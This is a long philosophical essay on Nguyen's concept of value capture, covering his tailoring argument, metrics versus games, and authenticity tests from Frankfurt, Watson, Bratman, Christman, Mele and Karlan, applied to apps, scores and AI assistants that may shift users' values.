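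People's values often change without their noticing, and often nobody minds, which supports Aboodi's view. A man moves from a city to a village, and ten years later he cares less about promotion and more about his neighbours. Buijsman and colleagues can reply that they require only that a person be able *in principle* to become aware of the change, as the man could if an old friend mentioned it. But a colleague could also point out the change to the nurse. The evidence they cite has the same weakness, because some people in the writing-assistant experiment did notice the assistant's bias, which suggests that the others could have noticed it too. Many of the AI cases pass the test if being able to notice is enough, and the villager fails it if people must actually notice. Unawareness alone therefore seems a poor basis for a distinct wrong.

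Aboodi's earlier work partly supports the other side. In a 2023 chapter on manipulation, Aboodi and Shlomo Cohen argued that manipulators disrespect a person's "deliberative project", her continuing effort to manage her conduct through ideals, plans and other commitments. Software could set back such a project without anyone manipulating her. If the nurse went into the job to comfort frightened people and has repeatedly committed herself to that, her new standard undermines something she has spent years building. Aboodi could answer that only people can show disrespect, so the nurse has suffered bad luck and not a wrong. But designers have reason to prevent bad luck they can foresee, just as a carmaker has reason to fix weak brakes that nobody sabotaged. Buijsman and colleagues may therefore be right about what designers should do, even if no one has wronged her. Her case is worse than the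 villager's because her new standard conflicts with her other commitments, and that conflict would remain if she had noticed the shift and felt unable to stop it.

The cultural objection has some support from psychology. *Which Humans* (2023) describes WEIRD populations as unusually individualistic and independent by global and historical standards. In *Enculturating the science of international development*, Thomas and Markus (2023) contrast two models of behaviour. The independent model centres on personal goals, self-expression and autonomy. The interdependent model, common in much of the Global South, centres on relationships, roles, obligations and responding to social norms. They warn that development programmes built only on the independent model work less well.

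The objection is also awkward for Buijsman and colleagues, who think people from other cultures are especially at risk. In *Weird* (2026), a Purposely Digital blog post, Carter describes autonomy as being the driver of one's own life and says AI threatens it most for people outside WEIRD cultures. If Aboodi is right, this worry applies a Western ideal to people who may not share it.

A person's central commitments need not be individualistic. A woman might, for example, never take a job abroad without first consulting her parents and elder brother. If she discusses her career for months with an assistant that keeps asking what she herself wants, she may gradually come to see her family's advice as a formality. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with language models temporarily shifted people's value priorities in this direction, towards a personal focus. She and her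 brother could both regret the change in her without believing that everyone should choose their own values, because she has lost a way of belonging to her family.

Someone who doesn't prize authenticity can still have reason to be wary of relying on AI. In *Facing the Dangerous Potential of Outsourcing Critical Thinking to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Aboodi argues, purely on the basis of likely consequences, for teaching people to think critically about AI. Even if an AI adviser had a perfect record, we could not justifiably rule out that it would mislead us when the stakes were high.

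The cultural objection is more convincing against the remedy that Buijsman and colleagues' account suggests, in which each person notices a shift and judges whether it fits who she is. The woman's brother may notice the change before she does, and she may think that her parents have a say in whether it suits her. A weekly prompt to reflect privately on her own values could take her further from the commitment she was losing.

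## Arguments that value capture harms people, and the objections

Nguyen's definition doesn't settle whether value capture harms anyone, so he considers three separate arguments that it does. The first is that controlling the details of your own values is good in itself. The second is that very explicit values are too thin for what people care about and discourage them from looking further, which is the idea behind value collapse. The third, which he develops, is that values made for institutions tend to fit individual people badly.

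### The tailoring argument

We can set it out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. People tend to live better by values that fit their own character and circumstances.
2. They get such values mainly by living under a value for a while and adjusting it in light of how that goes.
3. A captured person takes a value as given and doesn't adjust it.
4. An institution's version of a value is unlikely to fit her already.
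5. So her life will probably go worse than it would under a value she had adjusted herself.

The idea of adjustment comes from Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997). Millgram thinks people find their specific goals by trying them out, not by working them out from a general idea of the good life. For example, a new Montessori teacher starts to care about making small children independent because that is what such teachers care about. A year later she may be enjoying the details of her days, or she may be bored and listless. Either feeling is evidence about whether the goal suits her. Millgram mostly has large changes in mind, such as a new career after a midlife crisis, but Nguyen thinks the same process works for small adjustments within one activity.

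Nguyen's own example is his switch from harder climbs to more elegant ones, after which he came home from climbing trips restored. He kept the sport and changed only his standard for doing it well. In *The Score*, a book for general readers, Nguyen (2026) adds that he took the idea from a friend called Sherwood, who would reach the top of a route, declare the climb ugly, and repeat it until the movement felt beautiful. So the new standard also came from outside, but Nguyen spent months finding out whether it suited him.

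Groups can tailor their values too. Improvising comedians accept every suggestion and build on it, a rule they refined over many performances. Analytic philosophers prize harsh criticism, and adopting the other's standard would ruin either group.

The argument is instrumental, since it recommends tailoring our values only because doing so leads to a better life. Nguyen compares it to Hélène Landemore's defence of democracy, in which citizens should help make the laws because they know things about their circumstances that distant rulers don't. Someone could accept that defence without thinking that voting is good in itself. For the same reason, consent makes no difference to the tailoring argument. Someone who knowingly adopts a standardized value hasn't been deceived, but the value may still suit them poorly.

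The argument depends on a prediction about how people's lives will go, so it needs evidence, and there is little. Nguyen offers his own history as a climber and Millgram's account of how people learn what to want. Etkin found that people enjoyed walking less when they could see their step counts, which fits the argument, but her experiments were short and didn't test for value capture.

Feelings are also an awkward test of fit, because a score can produce them. The photographer is elated when a sunset gets 150 likes. If energy and interest show that a value suits someone, likes seem to suit her. In a footnote, Nguyen accepts that a captured person, such as a capitalist who lives entirely for money, can be wholehearted and energised. He could reply that such people would do better still under values of their own, and that their narrow attention keeps them from finding out. That may be true,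 but their feelings, which were supposed to be the guide, wouldn't show it.

### Why a better metric would not help

Someone might accept all this but blame the particular numbers, and say that if steps are a poor guide to fitness, engineers should build a watch that measures something better. *The Limits of Data* (Nguyen, 2024) argues against this optimism. When a city plans an overpass, officials can easily produce data on how much faster people will get to work. But they will struggle to produce data on the city's beauty, or on what happens to a community when a wall divides it, so these concerns tend to drop out of the discussion.

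Theodore Porter's history of quantification explains why institutions favor easy numbers. A teacher's written comments on an essay are rich, but a reader needs to know the subject and the course to use them. To produce an evaluation that strangers can use, an institution has to fix in advance what counts and leave out whatever takes local knowledge to understand. In Mounk's interview *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, Nguyen calls this the portability theory. The acre is portable in this sense, but the old English hide was not, because its size varied with the soil, the weather and even the movements of game. In *Seeing Like a State*, James Scott similarly argues that any large institution, including a corporation, can manage only what it can record in a standard form.

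School grades illustrate what is lost. Nguyen might give quite different advice to a future nurse and a future journalist in written comments, but a grade puts both students on one scale, which lets an admissions officer sort thousands of applicants in a spreadsheet and discard everyone below a cutoff. According to the historians Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, early American grades varied from school to school and were meant to encourage learning. Administrators and employers later pushed for grades they could read at a glance.

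On this view, a metric is useful to an institution because it is narrow, portable and fixed, and the same features make it a poor personal value. If every user could redefine a step or a like, the totals would mean nothing. The argument also applies to institutions with good intentions, since even a charity has to add up what its branches do.

In *Objectivity Laundering*, an extract from the 2026 book, Nguyen takes a further reason from the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who thinks that what counts as health depends partly on what a person wants from her body. A sprinter may accept pain in old age for a chance at an Olympic medal in two years. Nguyen wants knees that will survive regular ten-foot falls onto a pad well into his sixties. Someone else just wants to walk without pain for as long as possible. No single measure of a healthy knee could suit all three, even if doctors had unlimited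 data and no institution needed to read the result.

Institutions can still have good reasons to measure. Nguyen points out that large-scale data works well for antibiotics, because they act in much the same way on most human bodies and a laboratory can count the remaining bacteria. Body mass index is a poor goal for one person, but a sudden rise in it across a country is a useful warning. A standard measure may also happen to fit some individuals, as the difficulty scale fits the climbers who flourish using it. The fourth premise is therefore a claim about probability, and it is more plausible the more people's needs differ.

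### Does the argument apply to personalised systems?

Porter and Scott had forms and officials in mind. Software can treat each user differently, so it might avoid the problem, depending on what it personalises.

Most systems personalise content, so the photographer and her brother may have no posts in common in their feeds. But in the formula that X published, only the predicted probabilities vary by user, and the weights are the same for everyone. Nguyen illustrates how this happens with a story. A few years before ChatGPT, he met computer scientists who wanted to build an AI that could make good art. One team judged its output by how closely it resembled the Netflix shows that people watched for the most hours. When he objected that hours of viewing aren't the same as quality, they asked him for a better dataset.

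A system like that could make a different show for every viewer and still pursue the same objective with all of them. The company would have Porter's reason for using a single objective. It has to compare this month's version with last month's across millions of people, and it can add up hours watched but not one viewer's grief at a tragedy and another's delight in a farce. Because viewers never see this objective, it can harm them only by shifting their preferences or through the scores the company chooses to display.

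An app can also personalise a target. It might set 6,000 steps a day for one woman and 12,000 for her fitter neighbour. These targets suit them better than a standard 10,000 would, but both women still judge their exercise by steps, and neither will learn from the app that she would love canoeing.

An AI assistant could go further and personalise the standard itself. Suppose a man spends months telling an assistant how his evenings with friends went. The assistant proposes a standard of friendship written for him and revises it when he says something felt wrong. Nobody needs to compare his standard with anyone else's, so it doesn't have to be narrow or fixed to make it portable. He may still be captured, since he adopts each version as the assistant wrote it, but the value might fit him rather well.

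Nguyen could still argue that people know their own lives better than outsiders do. This is convincing when the outsider is a distant ministry, but less so when it is software with access to years of a man's messages. His watch may already record more about his sleep than he knows. Whether an evening bored him is harder to detect, because software has to infer it from what he says and does, and behaviour is weak evidence of values. A system that fitted standards to past behaviour would have given the photographer more likes to aim for. If the company also trained the assistant on users' ratings, users' standards would again depend on one uniform measure.

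The tailoring argument therefore applies fairly well to feeds and fitness apps, but less well to an assistant of this kind. If the assistant were better than people at adjusting their values, the argument would even support letting it do so.

Mounk raises a different objection, that prices are a uniform measure too, yet they serve very different tastes. A shopper on a tight budget can buy a cheap croissant at a discount supermarket, and a food lover can pay ten times as much at a boutique bakery. A book can be a huge commercial success if 0.1% of Americans buy it. Nguyen answers with the example of a house in San Diego where his wife's grandfather had built hidden staircases and secret rooms beside an elaborate food garden. After the grandparents died, the family sold the house to developers, who tore all this out because too few buyers would want it. Nguyen admits that he needs to think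 more about exactly what prices miss.

Mounk's point suggests that a uniform objective need not make everyone want the same things. But it is a better defense of prices than of likes, because the food lover can show how much she cares by paying more, while someone can give a photograph only one like, even if it changed their life.

### Consent, weak wills and borrowed values

Many captured people did reflect once, when they bought the device. A woman who hands her car keys to a friend before a party has decided in advance and doesn't want to reconsider at midnight, and a Fitbit owner could say the same about her daily target. This kind of precommitment works when people know beforehand what they will want later. Ridge's drinker, who does better by never drinking, may know that. Someone new to exercise buys the tracker before she has had the experience that could tell her what she will love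 about it. She could instead commit to the step count until spring and then ask whether she feels better, which would make the count a controlled proxy.

Scores also help people do what they would otherwise put off. Mounk took up weightlifting and found that much of the pleasure came from seeing his progress. He also describes talented people who drift without goals and are stuck twenty years later. Nguyen largely agrees. He says that he learned to notice how he moved by using the difficulty scale, and that without it he would never have discovered that movement could be beautiful. He draws on Talbot Brewer, who argues that beginners can't see what is valuable in an activity, so they start from a crude description, do the thing badly, see a little more, and revise their aims. A score that dominates a beginner's first year may therefore do her good, provided she can leave it behind.

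The objection also exposes a gap in the conclusion. Nguyen compares a captured life with one lived under tailored values, but for some people the realistic alternative is inactivity. Mounk makes a similar complaint about critics of the SAT, an American college admissions test. He argues that they should compare its bias with the bias of personal statements, for which rich parents can buy help. Likewise, capture could be worse than tailoring and still better than anything else the person was likely to do.

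Another objection is that large groups need shared targets. Nobody can raise vaccination rates or cut carbon emissions alone, and people would achieve little if each pursued a personal idea of a healthy climate. Nguyen accepts this and proposes "value federalism". Just as a federal country makes some laws nationally and leaves others to states or towns, people could pursue some values on the largest scale, others in small communities, and others by themselves. They would use each shared target only within the project it serves. For example, the manager of a vaccination clinic would work toward the national target in her job but wouldn't judge her friendships by it.

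Nguyen doesn't explain how to decide which values belong at which level. He sees little good in everyone pursuing the same version of fitness, for example, but a health service that pays to treat heart disease might see a lot of good in it. Confining a target to its proper level also takes the kind of control that captured people have lost. Still, the proposal shows that he objects to large-scale values only when they spread too far. In the interview with Mounk, he adds that the bluntness of a metric can be an advantage. If an employer refuses to believe that it discriminates, a simple count showing that only 5% of its staff are women may convince it when subtler evidence doesn't.

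Values that people adjust for themselves can also be worse than borrowed ones. Suppose a man finds honesty uncomfortable. After some experimenting, he decides to tell the truth only to people who would otherwise find out, and he feels much better. The new value suits him by Millgram's test, but his friends would prefer that he had kept the one he learned at school. The tailoring argument can't meet this objection because it is only about how well a life goes for the person or group living it. Refusing to adjust a moral rule is often a virtue, as in an official who won't take bribes under any circumstances. The argument is least open to this objection for Nguyen's own examples of values to keep personal or local, which are fitness, music and family organisation.

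Finally, a sceptic might see only badly designed incentives here, and some of Nguyen's cases do look like that. *A Philosopher's Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score* (Rothfeld, 2026) recounts from Nguyen's book that law schools, which rise in the rankings by rejecting more applicants, spent money encouraging people with little chance of admission to apply. Changing the formula would end that. But governments chased their place in the Human Development Index without any concrete reward, and Nguyen says people pursue likes even when likes don't matter for their jobs.

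Nguyen also describes his own capture by two rankings, of philosophy departments and of philosophy journals. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he says that he had given up any prospect of wealth to study questions he loved, and then began writing papers that bored him to move up the rankings. Ordinary incentives might explain this, because a high rank brings status and helps with jobs. Nguyen replies that the rankings have no official authority and confer status only because philosophers already believe in them. If so, capture can create incentives as well as respond to them. The harm of capture also differs from that of incentives alone, since a lecturer who writes dull papers purely for promotion knows what she is giving up and may return to her old questions once she is promoted.

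### Games, metrics and the 2026 book

Nguyen's definition is looser in the book than in the 2024 paper. Simplified versions of a person's values now "take over", although his short version of the definition still specifies that the person doesn't adapt them. The larger change is in what he blames. He had long thought institutional scores were bad because they were so explicit, but the scoring in games is just as explicit and gives players freedom. In chess or climbing, a precise goal draws people into kinds of thought and movement they wouldn't otherwise have tried.

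Nguyen told Mounk that it took him years to find an explanation that satisfied him, which is that people can change games easily but can't easily change metrics. One player can work through a Mario game normally while another races to finish it, and nobody needs to compare their points. A university can't let each department invent its own grades, because grades are meant to be compared. Nguyen says he used to think metrics were simply evil and dreamed of a world without them. He now thinks that what makes them useful can't be separated from their drawbacks.

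The book also describes a harm that reaches people who ignore the scores. Professional tasters rate wine on a 100-point scale. Nguyen explains that they taste it without food, because a wine that is superb with roast chicken might be hard to taste next to a peppery steak. High scores increase sales, so many winemakers now make big, fruity wines that score well when tasted alone but are less interesting with a meal. Someone who grows up with these wines may never learn what she is missing. This adds to the tailoring argument, which assumes that people can find the experiences they need to adjust their values. If enough winemakers follow the scores, those experiences become scarce for everyone.

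Reviewers have mostly praised the book. Rothfeld calls Nguyen "brilliant and wildly original" and thinks his comparison of games with institutions helps explain how optimisation has spoiled so much of life. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, is less impressed. He points out that Nguyen promises in the subtitle to tell readers how to stop playing somebody else's game, but admits near the end that stopping is incredibly hard and that he has no great answer. This is unsurprising given the theory, since one person can't change a measure that everyone else relies on.

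Martin also complains that Nguyen often conflates games with other things. The complaint has some force, because a person can walk away from a board game more easily than from her exam results. In the interview with Mounk, Nguyen defends the comparison by saying that thinking of a metric as a game reminds people that they usually have some choice. Nguyen himself will always have to report his citations to administrators, but he can decide how much to care about them.

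### The argument from autonomy

Many people's first objection to value capture is that the captured person no longer runs her own life. Henderson interprets the book this way in his favourable review, *Playing Somebody Else's Game*. Writers who publish online begin with their own idea of a good article and end up chasing clicks, and he thinks the work loses its meaning because they no longer pursue goals they chose for themselves. But a writer may deliberately choose to pursue clicks, and the tailoring argument doesn't depend on who chose the goal.

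Nguyen argued in an early version of his paper that capture violates autonomy. He explains in a note that he dropped this argument because it couldn't survive the objections in feminist work on relational autonomy, which criticises the ideal of a self-sufficient individual. If autonomy requires people to form their values independently, almost nobody is autonomous, since everyone learns what to care about from parents, friends and traditions. If it requires only that they agree to their values, the willing Fitbit owner is as autonomous as anyone. Nguyen would need a condition stricter than agreement but weaker than independence, which the jazz lover meets and the Fitbit owner doesn't. He says he is undecided whether a more refined argument could supply one.

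Nguyen hasn't given up the idea, though. In another note in the same paper, he discusses John Owens and Alan Cribb's view that fitness trackers may help people deliberate for themselves, even if the trackers can't remove the social inequalities that stop people from acting on their decisions. He answers that trackers undermine the deliberation too. In the 2026 book he goes further and writes that "value capture is the new bad faith". Existentialist philosophers used the term "bad faith" for pretending to have no choice, as when someone treats being a parent or a police officer as settling everything he must do.

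"Bad faith" describes some captured people well. When a student told Nguyen that health was easy to measure because weight loss was, Nguyen asked the class when they had all started to think that health meant weight loss. Some students were shocked that they had needed someone to point it out. But "bad faith" doesn't describe a woman who compares three fitness trackers, understands what each will do to her, and picks the one most likely to capture her values.

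The tailoring argument can't replace the argument from autonomy, because some cases seem troubling even though the values fit the person well. Suppose the man's assistant correctly works out what he should want from his friends, his job and his evenings, and he adopts each standard as it arrives and flourishes. The tailoring argument gives him no reason to object. If something is still wrong, it must be that these values aren't really his. To defend that claim, we need a test of when a value is someone's own that doesn't rely only on where it came from or how well it serves him.

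## Tests of endorsement: present attitudes and personal history

A person endorses a value when she accepts it as her own, but philosophers disagree about what that requires. Some think only her present attitudes matter, while others think it also matters how she came to have the value. Most of these views were developed in debates about free will and autonomy, with addicts and hypnotists in mind, so they need some adapting to apply to a photographer who judges her pictures by likes.

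### Wanting to want likes

Harry Frankfurt based his test on the fact that people have desires about their own desires. His 1971 article, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, describes an addict who craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to move him. If it does, he takes the drug intentionally but against his will. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that leads to action. *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (Frankfurt 2005) gives a later version of the test. A person wills freely when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to move her, and she is wholehearted if no desire at any higher level conflicts with it.

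The photographer thinks it silly to check the app at two in the morning and wishes the urge would go away. That desire isn't her own in Frankfurt's sense, even on nights when she gives in to it. But she is glad to let likes guide what she shoots, so she endorses that aim. The Disney laundry workers who resented their scoreboard would fail the test, like the unwilling addict, so the test detects some bad effects of scores.

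Frankfurt also distinguishes wanting something from caring about it. Someone may want to flick away a crumb, and be willing to act on that desire, but not mind if it disappears. If she cares about something, she wants to go on wanting it, and she is ready to revive the desire if it fades. We could therefore ask how the photographer would react if likes stopped exciting her. If she would be relieved, she doesn't care about them in this sense. The app makes this harder to find out because its reminders revive the desire before she has to.

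Frankfurt thinks that people identify with a motive, and so make it their own, when they accept it, whether with approval or in "weary resignation". A laundry worker who hated wanting a green name for five years and then stopped fighting the desire would pass this test. John Christman describes the underlying dilemma in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). If identifying with a desire only means acknowledging it as part of oneself, an addict can identify with his craving. If it means approving of the desire, the test is too strict, because a man's bad temper can be authentically his even though he disapproves of it.

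Another problem comes from Frankfurt's willing addict, who is glad of his craving but would be moved by it even if he weren't. Scanlon explains that on Frankfurt's early view, this addict acts freely but lacks free will, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on only by coincidence. The photographer may be in the same position. If she decided tomorrow that rope mattered more but still couldn't stop working for likes, her approval today would have little to do with what she does. The later version of the test sets this worry aside, since it requires only that her desires agree with one another.

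Gerald Dworkin's early version, from 1976, required a person to identify with her desires and also to have what he called procedural independence. This means that nobody produced the identification by subverting her capacity to reflect, for example through hypnosis or manipulation. The photographer probably passes if she simply read the counts and drew her own conclusions. She fails if the app secretly gave her first ten pictures a huge audience to get her hooked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Dworkin later dropped the requirement of identification, partly because of objections like the one about the bad temper. He instead required, among other things, the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire. The photographer has that capacity, although she hasn't used it for some time.

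### Judging and planning

*Free Agency* (Watson 1975) starts from judgements about what is good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet while seeing nothing good about doing so. He desires this but doesn't value it. Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and aims she would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. She acts freely to the extent that those values move her.

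The requirement of a cool moment matters because a desire can influence someone's judgement while it lasts. The photographer may think likes are very important while a new picture is gaining them, but not care about them on a Sunday walk without her phone. If so, she doesn't value them in Watson's sense. A researcher who surveyed her through the app just after she had posted could easily conclude that she does.

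Watson's test can also detect some attitudes that people absorb from outside. He describes someone brought up to think that divorce is always wrong, who still recoils from it although she sees no reason to stay married. Her aversion comes only from her upbringing, and Watson classes it with hunger and anger as a desire that doesn't depend on her judgement. Streaks can have the same effect, since a user may feel guilty about missing a day but can't think of any reason why 200 days in a row should matter.

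But the photographer's judgement agrees with her desire. Even on the Sunday walk, she would say that a good picture is one people respond to, and could defend this by saying that photography is a way of reaching people. She therefore passes Watson's original test. Watson conceded in a 1987 essay that people sometimes wholeheartedly do something they don't judge best, as someone might spend a Saturday chasing likes for fun. This makes the test too strict for some cases, but it doesn't help with hers.

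Michael Bratman bases his test on plans, specifically people's policies about which desires to count as reasons when they deliberate. A recovering gambler, for example, may refuse to give any weight to his desire to win back his losses. On Bratman's view, a person endorses a motive when it fits such a policy and none of her other policies conflict with that policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* contrasts this with Frankfurt's appeal to higher-order attitudes and Watson's appeal to evaluative judgements. Bratman thinks such policies can settle where a person stands because they connect her present actions with her past actions and future plans.

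The photographer gives weight to expected likes and none to rope, and she has arranged her weekends and savings accordingly. She does well on this test, and scores may help people pass it. Nguyen, drawing on Bratman, observes that clear policies let people decide quickly and consistently. His own example is to exercise every day until he gets a pleasant, warm, cheerful feeling. He can follow this policy because he recognises the feeling, but a step target is even easier to follow. Someone with a vague love of light and texture would choose differently every weekend, and so might look less self-governing than the photographer. Bratman could answer that trusting her eye is also a policy.

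### Why a captured person can pass

Nguyen accepts that captured people can be wholehearted, and he describes them as simplified rather than divided against themselves. He avoids the word "alienation" because critics of alienation usually describe people who are divided in this way, unable to identify with their work, and depressed.

The central difficulty for tests of present attitudes is that a person can begin to pass them as her capture deepens. Suppose that six months after joining the app, the photographer still went down to the quay to photograph rope, but was drawn to the sunsets and annoyed with herself when she gave in. At that point, she would have failed all of these tests with respect to likes. Now that she no longer cares about rope, the conflict is over and she passes, so if we used these tests to measure what the app had done to her, her deeper capture would look like recovery.

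Frankfurt would accept that result. He rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to produce them. On Frankfurt's account, people become responsible by identifying with some of their dispositions, whether or not they caused them. A person's present effort to manage herself is what counts, regardless of her history. Even if her will became harmonious through causes outside her control or blind chance, she would have as much freedom as a finite creature can reasonably hope for. The photographer's love of the craft came from a teacher or a library book, and nobody thinks it was any less her own for that.

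A test that is too demanding could also justify paternalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christman distinguishes basic autonomy, the status of a responsible person who can speak for herself, from an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches. Basic autonomy protects people from paternalism, so any plausible account has to grant it to most adults. If caring about likes were enough to lose it, the photographer's brother might be entitled to delete the app from her phone. But a person can lack autonomy in only one respect, as an addicted smoker does. We can therefore doubt that the photographer's standard for pictures is her own and still accept her right to run her life.

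### The regress, and approval that came from the app

If a desire is a person's own only when a higher-order desire backs it, the higher-order desire seems to need backing too, and so on without end. Watson raised this objection against Frankfurt, arguing that second-order volitions are just more desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. In 1971, Frankfurt had tried to stop the regress by saying that someone can commit herself decisively to a desire and so settle the question at every higher level, but Watson thought this was arbitrary.

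Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* reports that Frankfurt admitted his idea of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as an absence of restlessness or resistance towards one's motives. Satisfaction is a better place to stop because feeling no resistance isn't a further attitude that needs backing. But the photographer feels no resistance either. Taylor's *Identification and Quasi-Desires* argues that the account fails because it still depends on the attitudes a person takes towards her own desires.

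Watson thinks that people usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires should win. Their wish for one desire to win follows from the answer. He adds that nobody can step back from all her values at once, because she can question some only by relying on others. Piper replies in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that we would need reasons to trust the values someone judges by. Unless Watson can supply these, he has only moved the regress from desires to values.

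Even if one of these replies works, the photographer's approval of likes developed over the same two years, and on the same app, as her desire for them, so her approval isn't an independent check on that desire. Critics of Frankfurt have made this point about oppression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an oppressed person's judgements about herself may be as tainted as her everyday decisions, so her approval can't show that those decisions are untainted.

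*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) describes two ways philosophers have responded to the regress. Frankfurt and Bratman look for a structure in the person's present attitudes that can stop it. Dworkin, Christman and Alfred Mele add requirements about how she came to endorse a desire. Only the second response helps with approval that came from the app.

### Authentic decisions and authentic values

In *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, Karlan applies a test of present attitudes, adopting David Brink's view that people act authentically when they act on the ideals they reflectively and sincerely accept at the time. Karlan imagines Hallie, who is hiring for a junior job at a technology company and uses software to cut more than 250 applications to 15. She is committed to treating every applicant fairly, but such software often reproduces the biases of past hiring. If it did so here,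 her decision went against her own values and was inauthentic, even though she felt no conflict and the person she hired does the job well.

Karlan argues that such a mismatch matters even when the person could not have discovered it. In another case, a doctor called Dahlia has to treat an unconscious patient whose family she cannot reach. She relies on an algorithm that predicts what patients like this one want, and performs an aggressive procedure that saves the patient's life. The patient wakes up and says she would have refused it. Dahlia did her best with what she knew, but Karlan thinks she can reasonably regret acting against her commitment to respect patients' wishes.

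This test can detect application capture, which a test of satisfaction would miss. The academic who judges his articles by citations sincerely accepts understanding as his ideal, so he acts against it if he writes a fashionable paper that explains nothing, however contented he feels. On Karlan's account of authenticity, the academic has grounds for complaint that he could recognise himself if someone showed him what he was doing.

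The photographer has no such grounds, because her ideal has changed along with her behaviour. Karlan raises the same difficulty with a variation on Hallie's case in which she doesn't care about fairness at all. The biased shortlist then matches her values, so her decision is authentic. Karlan accepts this and takes it as a reason to doubt that authenticity is valuable in itself.

Suppose the first Hallie uses the software for three years and gradually stops caring about fairness because the shortlists come to seem normal. By Karlan's test, her decisions were inauthentic in the first year and are authentic in the fourth, although the software hasn't changed. Buijsman and colleagues call accounts like Karlan's static, and object that they assume the person formed her present values authentically. This is a fair point about the test's limits, but Karlan set out to say when a decision matches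 someone's values. We can use the test for that, but we need another to assess the values themselves.

### Christman on looking back

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman counts a person as autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he instead requires that she could now reflect on the value in light of how it arose, over a sustained period and in a variety of conditions, without feeling alienated from it. She is alienated if she feels and judges that she couldn't go on holding the value as part of a life story she accepts, not if she only wishes it were a little different. The later test deals better with someone who fought her piano lessons for years as a child and is now grateful for them.

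Christman requires that nothing distort the person's reflection, since otherwise a hypnotist could add an instruction to feel no alienation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that acceptance doesn't count if it takes place under conditions that effectively prevent reflection. It is enough that the person wouldn't feel alienated if she reflected without distortion, even if she never does.

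To apply the test, we would tell the photographer how her standard developed. For example, the app showed her rope picture to 200 people and a sunset to 5,000, and she took the difference in likes as a measure of the pictures' quality. She might be appalled to learn that she gave up the rope for that reason. Or she might shrug and say that every artist learns from an audience and every audience is partly an accident. The value is her own in the second case but not in the first. It seems right that the result can differ between two people with the same history, because that history may conflict with one person's commitments but not the other's.

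The most serious objection is that the app has already changed the photographer who reviews her history. If she now thinks that pictures are for getting responses, a story about how she learned to get responses won't trouble her. Christman can appeal to his requirement that her reflection not be distorted. Nguyen's idea of value collapse suggests that a captured person stops noticing whatever might correct her values, which could count as such a distortion. But monks and devoted cellists also stop noticing many things. We need a view about whether the photographer or the cellist has been misled before we can say that narrowed attention distorts only the photographer's reflection.

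Someone may also learn the whole history and remain as attached as before. A man who discovers that he supports a football team only because his uncle once had a spare scarf may laugh and keep going to matches. Christman's test correctly counts the loyalty as his own, since a trivial origin doesn't make it any less so. The test gives the same result for a photographer who laughs at the 200 and the 5,000. A defender could say that an attachment is legitimate if it survives full information, but some attachments may survive only because they were strong to begin with.

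### Mele's two philosophers

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele describes two equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth produces less because, after years of careful thought, she values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants more publications from Beth, so the university hires brainwashers to study Ann. Overnight, they implant Ann's values in Beth and remove any competing values. Beth wakes up delighted with her new devotion to work. On reflection, she approves of it as fully as Ann approves of her own.

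Ann and Beth now have the same values, judgements and policies, so any test based only on present attitudes must have the same result for both. Mele thinks the results should differ, because Ann governs herself with respect to these values and Beth doesn't. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities to control her own mental life, including her ability to assess and revise her values, and gave her values that she can't in practice get rid of. Mele makes an exception for people who arrange such a change for themselves.

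Frankfurt's view implies that Beth is as free as Ann. He could defend this by pointing out that Ann didn't choose her temperament or her early teachers either. That defense seems inadequate, because the brainwashers overrode a view that Beth had reached by careful thought, while nobody did that to Ann. Mele's test also gives him an answer to the objection that ordinary upbringing works without a child's consent. A toddler has hardly any capacity to assess values, so her parents have little to bypass. A fifteen-year-old on an image-sharing app is a harder case, because she is still developing that capacity.

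The example is persuasive partly because the change happens overnight. Suppose that instead of having Beth brainwashed, the dean puts up a screen in the corridor that ranks the staff by publications. Beth passes it every morning. At first she finds it vulgar, then she starts to check her position, and later she gives up her choir to finish an article. Two years later her values match Ann's. Nobody bypassed her judgement, since she thought about the ranking often and could have objected to it at any stage. By Mele's test, she seems to be autonomous with respect to her new values, although she is a clear case of value capture.

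The photographer resembles this second Beth. She read the counts, compared them and drew conclusions, sometimes bad ones. She could probably still get rid of her standard by leaving the app for a year. Repeated exposure to sunsets comes a little closer to bypassing her judgement, because it can change what looks good to her without giving her anything to assess. But people who move to the coast often come to love the sea in much the same way, and we don't usually doubt that the love is theirs.

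### Being able to notice

Buijsman and colleagues point out that philosophers agree on little about what makes a change of values authentic. They therefore propose only a basic condition, that a person must in principle be able to notice the change and so judge it against her practical identity. They don't claim that this is sufficient, so a change she notices could still be inauthentic. (Whether an unnoticed change also counts as manipulation is a separate dispute.)

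The photographer passes easily. If she scrolled back through two years of pictures, or if her friend who knows about lenses asked what happened to the rope, she would have to consider whether her new standard fits her other commitments.

People often don't notice the effects of an ordinary upbringing either, which raises the same difficulty as the case of the villager who gradually came to care less about promotion. If the condition requires people to actually notice a change, it rules out much of what they learned as children, but if they only need to be able to notice it, most of the AI cases meet the condition.

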